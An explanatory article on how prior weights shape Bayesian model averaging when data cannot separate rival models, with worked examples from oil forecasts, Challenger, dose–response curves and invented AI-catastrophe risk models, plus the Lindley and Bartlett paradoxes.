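# When evidence cannot separate rival models: prior weights in Bayesian model averaging and in estimates of AI catastrophe

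## How does Bayesian model averaging weight rival models?

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for making predictions when nobody knows which of several models is right. The analyst averages the predictions of all the models, weighting each by the model's probability given the data. That probability depends on how well the model predicted the data and how plausible the analyst thought it beforehand. If data are plentiful and the models predict them differently, predictive success usually decides the weights, but if data are scarce or the models predict the same observations, the weights stay close to where the analyst set them.

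Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe look like a hard case of this kind. Forecasters use sharply different models, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to score them against. Averaging is an obvious way to combine the models, and fairly simple arithmetic determines whether the average adds anything to the opinions that went into it.

### From prior weights to an averaged prediction

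Here, a model is a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities to possible observations and to an outcome of interest. In a catastrophe model, that outcome is a catastrophe caused by AI. The example below uses two catastrophe models, with probabilities invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Under the Low model, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1%, and under the High model it is 20%.

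Before using any data, the analyst gives each model a prior weight, which is the probability that the model is the right one. The prior weights add up to 1. Many models also contain unknown quantities, called parameters. For these the analyst needs a within-model prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters' possible values.

Now suppose the data consist of a single event, say a certain kind of accident with an AI system within the next year, and the accident happens. The Low model gave it a probability of 0.2. The High model has one unknown parameter, which is either "mild" or "severe". If mild, the accident had a probability of 0.4; if severe, 0.8. The within-model prior puts half its probability on each. Averaged over that prior, the High model gave the accident a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This figure is the model's marginal likelihood: the probability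 it gave to the observed data, averaged over its within-model prior. For a model M with a continuous parameter θ and data y, the sum becomes an integral:

$$p(y \mid M) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, which here is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in favour of High. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces this way of comparing models to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. It traces part of the name to Alan Turing, who used a similar "factor" in breaking Enigma codes.

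Bayes' theorem then turns prior weights into posterior weights, the probabilities of the models after the data. With K models on the list, the posterior weight of model k is

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}$$

For two models it is easier to work in odds, the weight of one divided by the weight of the other:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

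In words, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times prior odds. The averaged prediction for any outcome Δ is the sum of the models' predictions, each multiplied by its posterior weight:

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y)$$

Each model's own prediction may also shift as the data inform its parameters. To keep the example simple, assume that the mild or severe parameter bears only on accidents, so that the two forecasts of catastrophe stay at 1% and 20%. Three analysts who see the same accident and accept the same Bayes factor of 3, but who start from different prior weights, then arrive at these figures:

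| Prior weight on High | Averaged risk before the data | Posterior weight on High | Averaged risk after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.25 | 5.75% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 0.75 | 15.25% |
| 0.9 | 18.1% | 0.96 | 19.3% |

In the first row, the prior odds on High are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 1 to 3, a weight of 0.25, and the averaged risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%. The evidence has brought the analysts' estimates somewhat closer together. The highest was about six times the lowest before the accident and is a little over three times the lowest after it. But most of the remaining disagreement was there from the start. The first analyst would need a Bayes factor of 81 to reach a weight of 0.9 on High, the third analyst's starting weight.

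A Bayes factor of 3 is better read as a tripling of the odds on High than as a claim that High is probably true. Mattei cites the statisticians Lavine and Schervish for this reading. After tripling the odds, the first analyst still thinks Low is three times as likely as High.

A Bayes factor can be modest even when the data set isn't tiny. *Bayesian model selection and averaging*, an online textbook chapter, works through a case with 100 simulated observations from a bell curve centred on zero. One model fixes the centre at zero, which is correct, and the other leaves it free. Starting from equal prior weights, the correct model ends up with a posterior weight of 0.75, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.

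### Priors across models and priors inside them

The analyst's judgement enters this calculation in two places. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) splits a model into its structure, such as the form of an equation, and the parameters that have meaning only within that structure. The analyst needs prior weights over the structures and a within-model prior over the parameters of each structure.

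The table shows the effect of prior weights. The effect of a within-model prior is easier to miss because it passes through the marginal likelihood and so looks like part of the evidence. Suppose the analyst in the middle row keeps equal weights on Low and High but, within the High model, gives "mild" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. High's marginal likelihood drops from 0.6 to 0.44, and the Bayes factor from 3 to 2.2. The posterior weight on High falls from 0.75 to 0.69, and the averaged risk from 15.25% to 14.1%, even though the accident and the prior weights are the same. This shift is small, but a within-model prior spread over a very wide range of values can move the weights much further.

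The textbook chapter describes equal prior weights as customary when there are only a few models and no strong reason to choose otherwise. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes an analysis of a clinical trial that instead used an earlier trial, ACTG019, to set its prior weights, giving more weight to models that had better predicted the earlier results. The new trial then did little to change the weights. Among the models that included patients' CD4 count (a measure of immune cells), the log marginal likelihoods differed by less than 0.2, so no Bayes factor between them was larger than about 1.2. The leading models all included a treatment effect, but the model with the highest marginal likelihood on the new data included only the CD4 count, so the high posterior weight on a treatment effect came mainly from the older trial.

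Posterior weights can therefore stay close to the prior weights even when nothing has gone wrong. In this case the prior weights summarised an earlier experiment, so relying on them is reasonable. But they would have moved just as little if someone had made them up, because the formula treats a prior weight of 0.5 the same way whatever its basis. In the limiting case where two models give every possible observation the same probability, the Bayes factor is always 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

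### Why statisticians proposed averaging

The usual alternative is to search the data for the best model and then treat it as if it were known to be true. Draper objects that the search itself shows the analyst was unsure, yet the final answer leaves out this uncertainty. The error bars tend to be too narrow because they don't include the chance that the chosen model is wrong.

Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University gathered 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios about supply, demand and growth. Their report focused on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested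 some $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

Draper redid the exercise with all twelve scenarios, equal weights on the ten models, and an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. The central 90% of the new distribution ran from about $20 to $92. Differences between scenarios accounted for about 40% of the total variance, differences between models for another 40%, and forecasting error for the rest. The new distribution was a real improvement and used only information available in 1980, but $13 still fell just below its 1st percentile. Draper assigned the scenario probabilities by counting how many unusual conditions each scenario needed, and no data updated them. Other plausible sets of scenario weights led to similar conclusions. The range widened because Draper included more possibilities, without any use of Bayes' theorem.

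In Draper's other example, the data partly separate the models. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after its launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six models of how temperature affects erosion of the seals, each with a prior weight of one sixth. The model with no temperature effect, a view some of those involved in the launch decision had favoured, fell to a posterior weight of 0.005. Three of the others ended with about 0.3 each, and the last two with about 0.06 each.

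Those five surviving models fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, but their average predictions for the chance of erosion in a joint at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. Averaging across the models gave 0.88, the same as an earlier analysis had obtained from a single model, but corrected that analysis's overconfidence by widening the 90% interval from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1. The decision would not have changed, because both analyses implied that the launch was far too dangerous.

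Fragoso and Louzada (2015) trace the idea of combining predictions in this way to a 1965 paper by Roberts. Draper attributes its slow uptake to the difficulty of the computations, which faster methods had eased by the 1990s. In *Bayesian model averaging*, a tutorial that did much to explain the method, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) also warn that ignoring model uncertainty leads to overconfidence and to decisions that are riskier than the people making them believe. In their examples, averaging also improved predictions on data that the models had not seen.

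It is less clear how large that last benefit is in general. A discussant of the tutorial found that, in its results for patients with a liver disease, the advantage of averaging in picking out those at high risk was within the statistical noise. According to the online textbook chapter, averaging often predicts less accurately than good alternatives. In one of its examples, with 262 colon cancer patients and 20 genes as predictors, ordinary regression on all 20 genes did better than averaging, but with 172 genes averaging did much better. The argument that averaging gives realistic error bars seems stronger than the argument that it improves predictions.

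### If the true model is not on the list

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, as Porwal and Raftery (2022) state in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*. Posterior weights add up to 1 because the denominator in Bayes' theorem sums over only the listed models. A posterior weight of 0.75 on High means that High has a 0.75 probability of being true, given the data, both kinds of prior, and the assumption that either High or Low is true.

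Statisticians call the case "M-closed" when the assumption holds and the true model is on the list. In the "M-open" case, which is surely more common, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider averaging appropriate only in the M-closed case. Outside it, as data accumulate, the weight concentrates on whichever listed model is closest to the truth, even though that model may still be a bad one. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the model's, averaged over data from the true process.

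Mattei suggests a looser reading that is still defensible, in which a posterior weight is the probability that a model is the most useful one in the set, in the way that Newtonian mechanics is useful though false. Even then, a weight close to 1 may mean only that the rival models are even less useful. In the invented example, High gave the accident a probability of 0.6 and Low gave it 0.2. If the figures had been 0.006 and 0.002, the accident would have been very unlikely under both models, and an analyst ought to wonder whether either was any good. But the Bayes factor would still be 3, and every number in the table would be the same. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a model fits the data at all, because comparing models with one another does not test this.

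Analysts cannot solve this problem by listing every conceivable model. Draper points out that fully describing the possible models for just ten yes-or-no observations takes more than a thousand dimensions, far more than ten observations could ever sort through. The analyst therefore has to leave out almost every model, and a model left out has a prior weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. In the invented example, the averaged risk must stay between 1% and 20%, even if the truth is a third model that puts the risk at 60% or at one in a million.

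Draper considers reserving some weight for "something else" but concludes that the problem has no solution, because nobody can say how much weight to reserve or where to put it. An analyst who reserved 0.1, for example, would also have to choose a probability of catastrophe under "something else" to include it in the average, and a probability of the accident under it to update its weight, which would amount to writing down a third model.

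## When can data not tell rival models apart?

Even when the true model is on the list, the data may fail to identify it. Some models predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. Some differ so slightly that separating them takes more data than anybody has. Others agree closely wherever there are data and diverge only where the analyst needs a forecast. In all three cases the posterior weights stay close to the prior weights, but the remedy, if there is one, differs from case to case.

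### Models that predict the same observations

Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every observation that anyone could make. Then $p(y \mid M_1) = p(y \mid M_2)$ for every possible data set $y$, so the Bayes factor is 1 and

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = 1 \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

The proof does not depend on the number of observations. After ten observations or a million, the odds are still the prior odds the analyst chose.

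Unknown parameters add a complication. Suppose both models describe the data through the same measurable quantities φ, such as averages and correlations, and so agree on $p(y \mid \varphi)$. The marginal likelihood of model k is then

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid M_k)\, d\varphi$$

If the two models also put the same within-model prior on φ, these integrals are equal for every data set and the proof still holds. If they put different priors on φ, the Bayes factor can differ from 1, but only because of those priors. The data still carry no information about the assumptions that distinguish the models.

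Cause and effect provide a simple example. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, considers an agency that finds a strong correlation between taking a job training programme and being in work. Perhaps the training gets people jobs, or perhaps people with good job prospects are the ones who sign up. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a very large survey finds the following shares of the population:

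| | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40% | 10% |
| Untrained | 20% | 30% |

On the first account, half the population happens to take the training, which raises the chance of having a job from 40% to 80%. On the second, 60% of people were going to have a job anyway, and two-thirds of them sign up for training, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Both accounts reproduce all four figures exactly. The same problem arises with two continuous variables that follow bell curves and have a correlation of, say, 0.6. Writing Y as 0.6 times X plus noise gives the same joint distribution as writing X as 0.6 times Y plus noise.

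If the agency trained everybody, employment would rise to 80% under the first account and stay at 60% under the second. An analyst with a prior weight of 0.1 on the first account forecasts 62%, one with 0.5 forecasts 70%, and one with 0.9 forecasts 78%. Enlarging the survey would make the four figures in the table more precise, but it would not bring these forecasts closer together.

Kaptein notes that the data can reveal the direction of causation, given some fairly strong assumptions, if the relationship is curved or the noise is larger for some values than for others. But there is no general method for computing the probability of each direction, and Kaptein knows of no practical method that works well for a yes-or-no treatment like this one. A better option is to collect a different kind of data. The two accounts are equivalent only for survey data, and an agency that assigned training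 places by lottery would soon see which was right.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, ask whether output falls after an unexpected tightening of monetary policy, using American quarterly data from 1965 to 2005. Their first two models both assume that output does not react within the same quarter. One also makes the controversial assumption that inflation doesn't react within the quarter either. The model with this extra assumption yields a single best estimate, which is that output falls, while the other yields only a range that includes both falls and rises. No pattern in the data could count against the extra assumption, so the two models, given a common prior on the reduced-form parameters φ, each kept their starting weight of 0.5.

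Since the data could not determine the weight, the economists calculated how much prior weight a reader would need to put on the stricter model to reach a given conclusion. That weight must exceed 0.28 for the whole range of averaged estimates to lie below zero three quarters after the tightening. Reporting this threshold seems more useful than reporting an average at equal weights, because readers can compare it with their own opinion. However, the conclusion it supports is fairly weak, since even at equal weights the 90% range around the averaged estimates still included a rise in output.

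The same paper shows what happens as the data grow without limit. The weight on any model that is inconsistent with the true φ goes to zero. Two models that are both consistent with it end up with odds of

$$\frac{p(\varphi_{\text{true}} \mid M_1)}{p(\varphi_{\text{true}} \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

The analyst chose both factors before seeing any data. The data determine only the value of φ at which to compare the two within-model priors.

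### Models that differ, but not by enough

Most rival models do make different predictions, and the speed at which data separate them depends on how different. Suppose that M₁ is true and that the observations are independent. Each observation x multiplies the Bayes factor by p₁(x)/p₂(x), and so adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log Bayes factor. The average amount added is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of closeness to the truth from the previous section:

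$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \sum_x p_1(x) \ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$$

D is zero if the two models make the same predictions and positive otherwise. After n observations, the expected log Bayes factor in favour of the true model is n × D.

Take an event that either happens or doesn't in a given year. The true rate is 12% and the rival model says 10%. Then

$$D = 0.12 \ln \frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88 \ln \frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.0021$$

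When D is 0.0021, the expected log Bayes factor takes about 1,100 years of observations (2.3/0.0021) to reach ln 10, or about 2.3. If the true rate is 50% and the rate is still 10% under the rival model, D is about 0.51 and five years are enough.

If the event happens in a given year, the Bayes factor for the 12% model is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, which raises prior weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on that model to 0.118, 0.545 and 0.915. If the event doesn't happen, the Bayes factor is 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98, so about eight years without the event cancel out one year with it. An analyst's weights could therefore be roughly the same after decades of data.

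A long record can also produce a Bayes factor of this size. Giacomini and colleagues compared their stricter model with a third one, whose assumptions about the direction of certain effects do rule out some patterns in the data. Forty years of quarterly figures gave a Bayes factor of 1.21 in favour of the third model, raising that model's weight from 0.5 to 0.55. In that comparison, a reader would need a prior weight above 0.83 on the stricter model to conclude that output falls.

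The figure of 1,100 years is also only an average. The number of events varies enough by chance that, after 1,100 years, the Bayes factor still has roughly a 15% probability of favouring the wrong model. Schöniger (2016), in *Bayesian Assessment of Conceptual Uncertainty in Hydrosystem Modeling*, found the same kind of instability in real data. She compared four models of how crops take up water, then repeated the comparison many times, adding new random measurement errors to the data each time. The weights of the two best models varied so much that she could not say with confidence which was better.

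With enough data, even trivial differences between models become decisive. In another of Schöniger's examples, two versions of a model of a German river differed slightly in how they represented the soil, and nine years of daily flow measurements gave one of them nearly all the weight. She attributes this partly to the assumption that each day's error was independent of the previous day's. If errors persist from day to day, thousands of measurements carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones, and n × D overstates the evidence. A model can therefore get a posterior weight near 1 even when the data are not informative.

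Collecting a different kind of data is often better than collecting more of the same. In the job training example, the divergence between the two accounts is zero for a survey of any size. For a lottery that gives half the applicants a place, the divergence is about 0.09 per person, so fewer than 30 people would bring the expected log Bayes factor to ln 10.

Rival models of catastrophe risk are hard to tell apart because the most informative observation would be a catastrophe itself. Under the two invented models of the previous section, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1% (Low) or 20% (High). A century without one would have a probability of 0.99 under Low and 0.80 under High, a Bayes factor of only 1.24 in favour of Low. A catastrophe would give a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of High, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to update the weights.

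One can argue that survivors should not count their survival as evidence. Anyone able to check was bound to find that they had survived, so on that view the finding has a probability of 1 under both models, and the Bayes factor is 1 instead of 1.24. The choice hardly matters for these two models, since a weight of 0.5 on Low rises only to 0.55 if survival counts and stays at 0.5 if it doesn't. It would matter a lot for a model that made extinction this century nearly certain. Either way, evidence that shifts the weights between Low and High by much has to come from events that leave observers alive, such as lesser accidents, and the two models must give those events different probabilities.

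### Models that diverge beyond the data

Regulators who set safe limits for toxic chemicals need to know the risk at doses far below those at which anyone can measure it. Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010) show in *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* that if 100 animals receive a dose and none falls ill, the 95% upper bound on the risk is still about 3%. A regulator may care about risks of 1 in 100,000, which is about 3,000 times smaller. Lowering the upper bound that far would take about 300,000 animals, with none falling ill.

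Toxicologists therefore measure at high doses, fit a curve, and extend it downwards, but many curves fit the data. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, took an example from an official American report in which people's sensitivity to a chemical follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). They compared it with a gamma distribution, another standard curve, which matched it fairly closely over most of the observable range. At the dose where the risk was 1 in 100,000 under the log-normal curve, it was 1 in 100 under the gamma curve.

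The data did not favour the log-normal curve. The same researchers fitted it and two alternatives to 198 data sets on differences in how people's bodies process chemicals. The log-normal curve fitted best in 38 of them, the gamma curve in 77 and a relative of the gamma curve in 83, and in most cases the differences in fit were very small. They also point out that one can construct a curve that matches the log-normal exactly wherever the risk is above 1%, then drops to zero at half the dose that gives a 1% risk. Data from the range above 1% cannot tell that curve and the log-normal apart.

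Crump, Chen and colleagues argue that better biology has not settled which curve is right. Models that follow cells through the stages of becoming cancerous still need a curve linking the dose to some step in the process, and the modeller has to choose that curve on the same limited evidence. In a model of lung cancer from ceramic fibres, two choices that fitted the rat data about equally well gave risks that differed about 100-fold at a low exposure. A model of formaldehyde, which drew on 20 years of research, put the cancer risk at ordinary exposures at one in a million or less, and its developers described their estimates as conservative. A later analysis changed the assumed division and death rates of precancerous cells by amounts too small to noticeably worsen the fit, and the estimated risk rose by several orders of magnitude.

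Averaging rival models doesn't remove the problem, because the result can depend heavily on their prior weights. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting where 17 experts discussed model averaging as a way to deal with rival dose–response curves, and notes that analysts often give the curves equal prior weights. Suppose an analyst does this with the log-normal and gamma curves above, and the high-dose data don't change the weights. The averaged risk is then about 1 in 200, which is half the gamma curve's figure, because the log-normal curve's figure is too small to add much. With a prior weight of 0.1 on the gamma curve, the averaged risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

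Most experts at the meeting favoured a straight line down to zero dose, with no safe threshold. They argued partly from how much people vary and partly from large human studies of lead, ozone, tobacco smoke and a few other hazards, which show no clear threshold. This evidence is about other substances, so it enters the calculation for a new chemical through the prior weights. Weights set this way are much better justified than equal weights chosen for lack of anything better.

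Draper's *Challenger* models had the same problem, because the launch was much colder than any earlier flight. Catastrophe models have it too if they make the same predictions about existing AI systems but different ones about much more capable systems. Even many more observations of existing systems would then do little to change the weights.

### Do priors wash out?

The standard Bayesian reply to the complaint that prior weights are subjective is that the weights stop mattering with enough data. Leonard Savage gave an early version in 1954. Suppose people agree on a finite list of models and what each one predicts, the true model is on the list, and everyone gives that model some weight. If the observations are independent and no rival predicts the same distribution as the true model, everyone's posterior weight on the true model almost certainly approaches 1.

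The log posterior odds are the fixed log prior odds plus a term that grows on average by the divergence, D, with every observation. If D is above zero, that term eventually outweighs any prior odds, but this can take a long time. Someone with a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model starts with odds 81 times lower than someone with a prior weight of 0.9. With rates of 12% and 10%, the first person needs about 2,100 years of observations on average to reach the second person's starting odds. If D is zero, the first person never reaches them.

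David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which doesn't require independent observations or a finite list. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the statement and a proof. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless stream of data, and suppose that P gives some probability to every event that Q considers possible. After n observations, take the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A in the rest of the stream:

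$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right|$$

By the theorem, this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If each gives positive probability to every event that the other does, both give probability 1 to this convergence.

The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far, which is a Bayes factor between the two people. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a finite positive value, so neither person ends up with all the weight. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, both people must give about the same probability to whatever comes next, because otherwise the new data would change the ratio again. Their forecasts therefore converge as the Bayes factor stops changing.

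Only forecasts of future data merge, and people can agree on those while disagreeing permanently about the models. Analysts who dispute the direction of cause and effect in the job training survey already make identical forecasts for the next survey, but they will go on disagreeing about what effect training everybody would have.

The condition about what people consider possible is also strict, because it covers long-run averages as well as finite runs of years. Suppose one person is certain that the yearly rate of some event is 10% and another is certain that it is 12%. Both consider every finite run of years possible, but each rules out the other's long-run average. QuantEcon shows that in cases like this the gap stays at its maximum of 1 for ever. The same can happen if an analyst leaves a model off the list.

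The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, which can be slow even when the process is simple and data are plentiful. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. But the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so halving it would take about 1,800 more.

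Forecasters' opinions about AI catastrophe may converge, but the theorems don't guarantee that this will happen in time. They describe what happens as the record grows without end, whereas a forecast of a catastrophe is useful only before the catastrophe happens, and a bad enough catastrophe would end the record. Savage's version also requires people to agree on what each model predicts, which is hard when the models are informal.

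### Testing in advance whether the weights could move

An analyst can check before collecting data whether the data could separate the models. Anneli Schöniger and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Finding the right balance between groundwater model complexity and experimental effort* (2015). The analyst picks one model, draws parameter values from its within-model prior, and simulates a data set of the size that the real study will produce. The analyst then computes the posterior weights of all the models on the simulated data. Averaging these weights over many simulations gives the weights to expect if the chosen model is true. Repeating the procedure for every model produces a square table called the "model confusion matrix". Its diagonal shows the average weight each model gets on data it generated, and the other entries show which models are hard to tell apart.

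With equal prior weights and ten years of data, the true model gets an average posterior weight of 0.505 when the two rates are 12% and 10%, and 0.90 when they are 50% and 10%. When the models are observationally equivalent and share a prior on φ, it gets exactly 0.5.

The groundwater researchers applied the test to a sandbox experiment in which pumping tests measured how water moves through layers of sand. They compared four models of how easily water flows through each part of the box. The simplest used a single value for all of the sand, and the most complex let the value vary across 12,480 grid cells. Schöniger reports that the method recovered the simplest model almost perfectly from even one pumping test. A model with a separate value for each geological layer also came out ahead on data it had generated, though less decisively. A third model, which interpolated between selected points,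 needed more than one pumping test to come out ahead and never got more than half the weight. The most complex model lost to the interpolating model on its own data even with six pumping tests, so the weights would have favored the wrong model if the most complex one had been true.

The layered model ranked first on the real measurements. The simulations alone could not rule out that it did so only because it was simple, so Schöniger tested a version that was about as simple but had layers that ignored the actual geology. That version ranked last, which suggests that the layered model ranked first because its layers matched the geology.

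Other researchers have since used the test more widely. Two papers on minerals that form underground, *Surrogate-based Bayesian Comparison of Computationally Expensive Models* (2020) and *Numerical Investigation of Preferential Flow Paths in Enzymatically Induced Calcite Precipitation* (2025), add the real data to the table as an extra row and column to see which model's simulated data the real data most resemble. In psychology, *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) ran a similar check with 2,000 simulated data sets for each of four models of decision-making. Again, the more complex models were harder to identify from the data they had generated.

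The test cannot show that every model on the list is wrong, because each simulated data set comes from one of those models. Its results also depend on the within-model priors the analyst chose. Nor does it show whether a failure to separate two models matters, so the analyst also has to compare their forecasts of the outcome of interest. Confusing two dose–response curves is serious if their estimates of risk at low doses differ a thousandfold, but harmless if those estimates are the same.

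Analysts can run the same test on catastrophe models if the models are specific enough to simulate. Each model has to assign probabilities to things that people might observe in the next few years, not only to the catastrophe. If the weights barely change in the simulations, the analyst knows in advance that any average over those models will mostly reflect the prior weights.

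## Why does a vague prior inside a model change that model's weight?

A vague prior can shift a model's weight far more than the small change of prior in the accident example did. A model's marginal likelihood is its likelihood averaged over every parameter value the prior covers, so if most of those values fit the data badly, the average is low even when one of them fits perfectly. An analyst who picks a very wide prior to stay neutral about a parameter therefore lowers the whole model's weight, often without meaning to.

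### The Bayes factor for a normal mean

The standard illustration has one unknown number. *The Lindley paradox* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2016) gives an example in which a biophysicist tries to move a tiny bead and then measures its position n times. Suppose each measurement is the true displacement μ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Under the null hypothesis, the bead has not moved, so μ is exactly 0. Under the alternative, it has moved by an unknown amount, and the within-model prior on μ is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. A larger τ means a vaguer prior.

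Only the average measurement, x̄, matters for the comparison. Under the null, x̄ follows a bell curve around 0 with variance 1/n. Under the alternative, x̄ also varies because the displacement itself is uncertain, and the two variances add up to τ² + 1/n. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is the height of the first curve at x̄ divided by the height of the second:

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 1/n}{1/n}}\;\exp\left\{-\frac{\bar{x}^2}{2}\left(n - \frac{1}{\tau^2 + 1/n}\right)\right\}$$

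Writing z = √n x̄ for the number of standard errors between x̄ and zero, this simplifies to

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + n\tau^2}\;\exp\left\{-\frac{z^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + n\tau^2}\right)\right\}$$

The exponential term reflects how badly zero fits the data, and it never falls below $e^{-z^2/2}$. The square root grows without limit as nτ² increases, so for any fixed z, the data favour the null once nτ² is large enough.

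Sample size and prior variance enter the formula only as a product. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that one can therefore read it in two ways. Letting the sample grow while the prior stays the same gives Lindley's paradox, and letting the prior widen while the data stay the same gives Bartlett's.

### Lindley's paradox: the sample grows

In a conventional significance test, the p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the null were true. Many scientists reject the null if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which here means a z at least 1.96 from zero. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, held the p-value fixed and let the sample grow. With τ = 1, equal prior weights and a p-value of exactly 0.05, the null's posterior weight is 0.37 after 10 measurements, 0.60 after 100 and 0.82 after 1,000. At n = 16,816 it reaches 0.95, so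 a Bayesian would be 95% sure that the null is true even though the significance test rejects it.

Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, gives this figure and others for stricter significance levels, but the paper prints the formula upside down. Its entry for a p-value of 0.01 and a posterior weight of 0.99 is also wrong. It lists about 2.2 million observations, but the correct formula gives about 7.46 million.

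The small size of the effect makes the result less strange. With 16,816 measurements, a z of 1.96 means an average displacement of only 0.015. Under the alternative, displacements are typically around 1, which would give a z of around 130. So a z of 1.96, though mildly surprising if the bead has not moved, is much more surprising if it has moved by an amount drawn from the alternative's prior.

The paradox can arise without a vague prior. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, adapt an example by the statistician Jack Good, in which a bag holds ten balls and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Getting 120 white balls in 200 draws, 429 in 780 or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006 in each case. The closest alternative with more white balls is six. The first result is 56 times as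 likely with six white balls as with five, and the second is about equally likely either way. The third, in which 51% of the draws are white, is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely with five as with six.

Lindley concluded that the meaning of a 5% significance level depends on sample size. In the bead example, the z at which the Bayes factor equals 1 rises from about 2.2 with 100 measurements to 3.0 with 10,000 and 3.7 with a million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) treats the paradox as a direct consequence of this slow, logarithmic rise, not a defect in either school of statistics. Robert adds that in practice z would not stay at 1.96 as data accumulated. If the null is true, z varies around zero, and if it is false, z grows without limit and both methods eventually reject the null.

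Data can reduce a point null's weight to almost nothing. Lindley discussed experiments in which a Mrs Stewart tried to identify a target by telepathy, with a one in five chance of guessing correctly. She succeeded 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, about 2,000 more than expected by chance. Starting from equal weights, Lindley put the posterior probability of "no telepathy" at around 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Neither hypothesis allowed for cheating or a badly run experiment, so this result is better evidence against pure chance than for telepathy.

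### Bartlett's paradox: the prior widens

Now keep the data fixed. Suppose 100 measurements give an average displacement of 0.25, so that z = 2.5 and the p-value is 0.012. With equal prior weights on the two hypotheses, only the width of the prior on μ differs between the rows of this table:

| Prior scale τ | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior weight of the null | Estimate of μ if the bead moved | Averaged estimate of μ |
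|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.248 ± 0.100 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.81 | 0.250 ± 0.100 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 44 | 0.98 | 0.250 ± 0.100 | 0.006 |

The same measurements are evidence that the bead moved under the prior in the first row, and strong evidence that it didn't under the prior in the last. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) shows that whenever z is beyond 1 in either direction, there is exactly one prior width at which the Bayes factor switches from favoring the alternative to favoring the null. Here that width is τ = 2.26. Narrowing the prior helps the alternative only until τ is about 0.23, where the null's weight reaches its minimum of 0.15. As τ shrinks further, the two hypotheses become indistinguishable.

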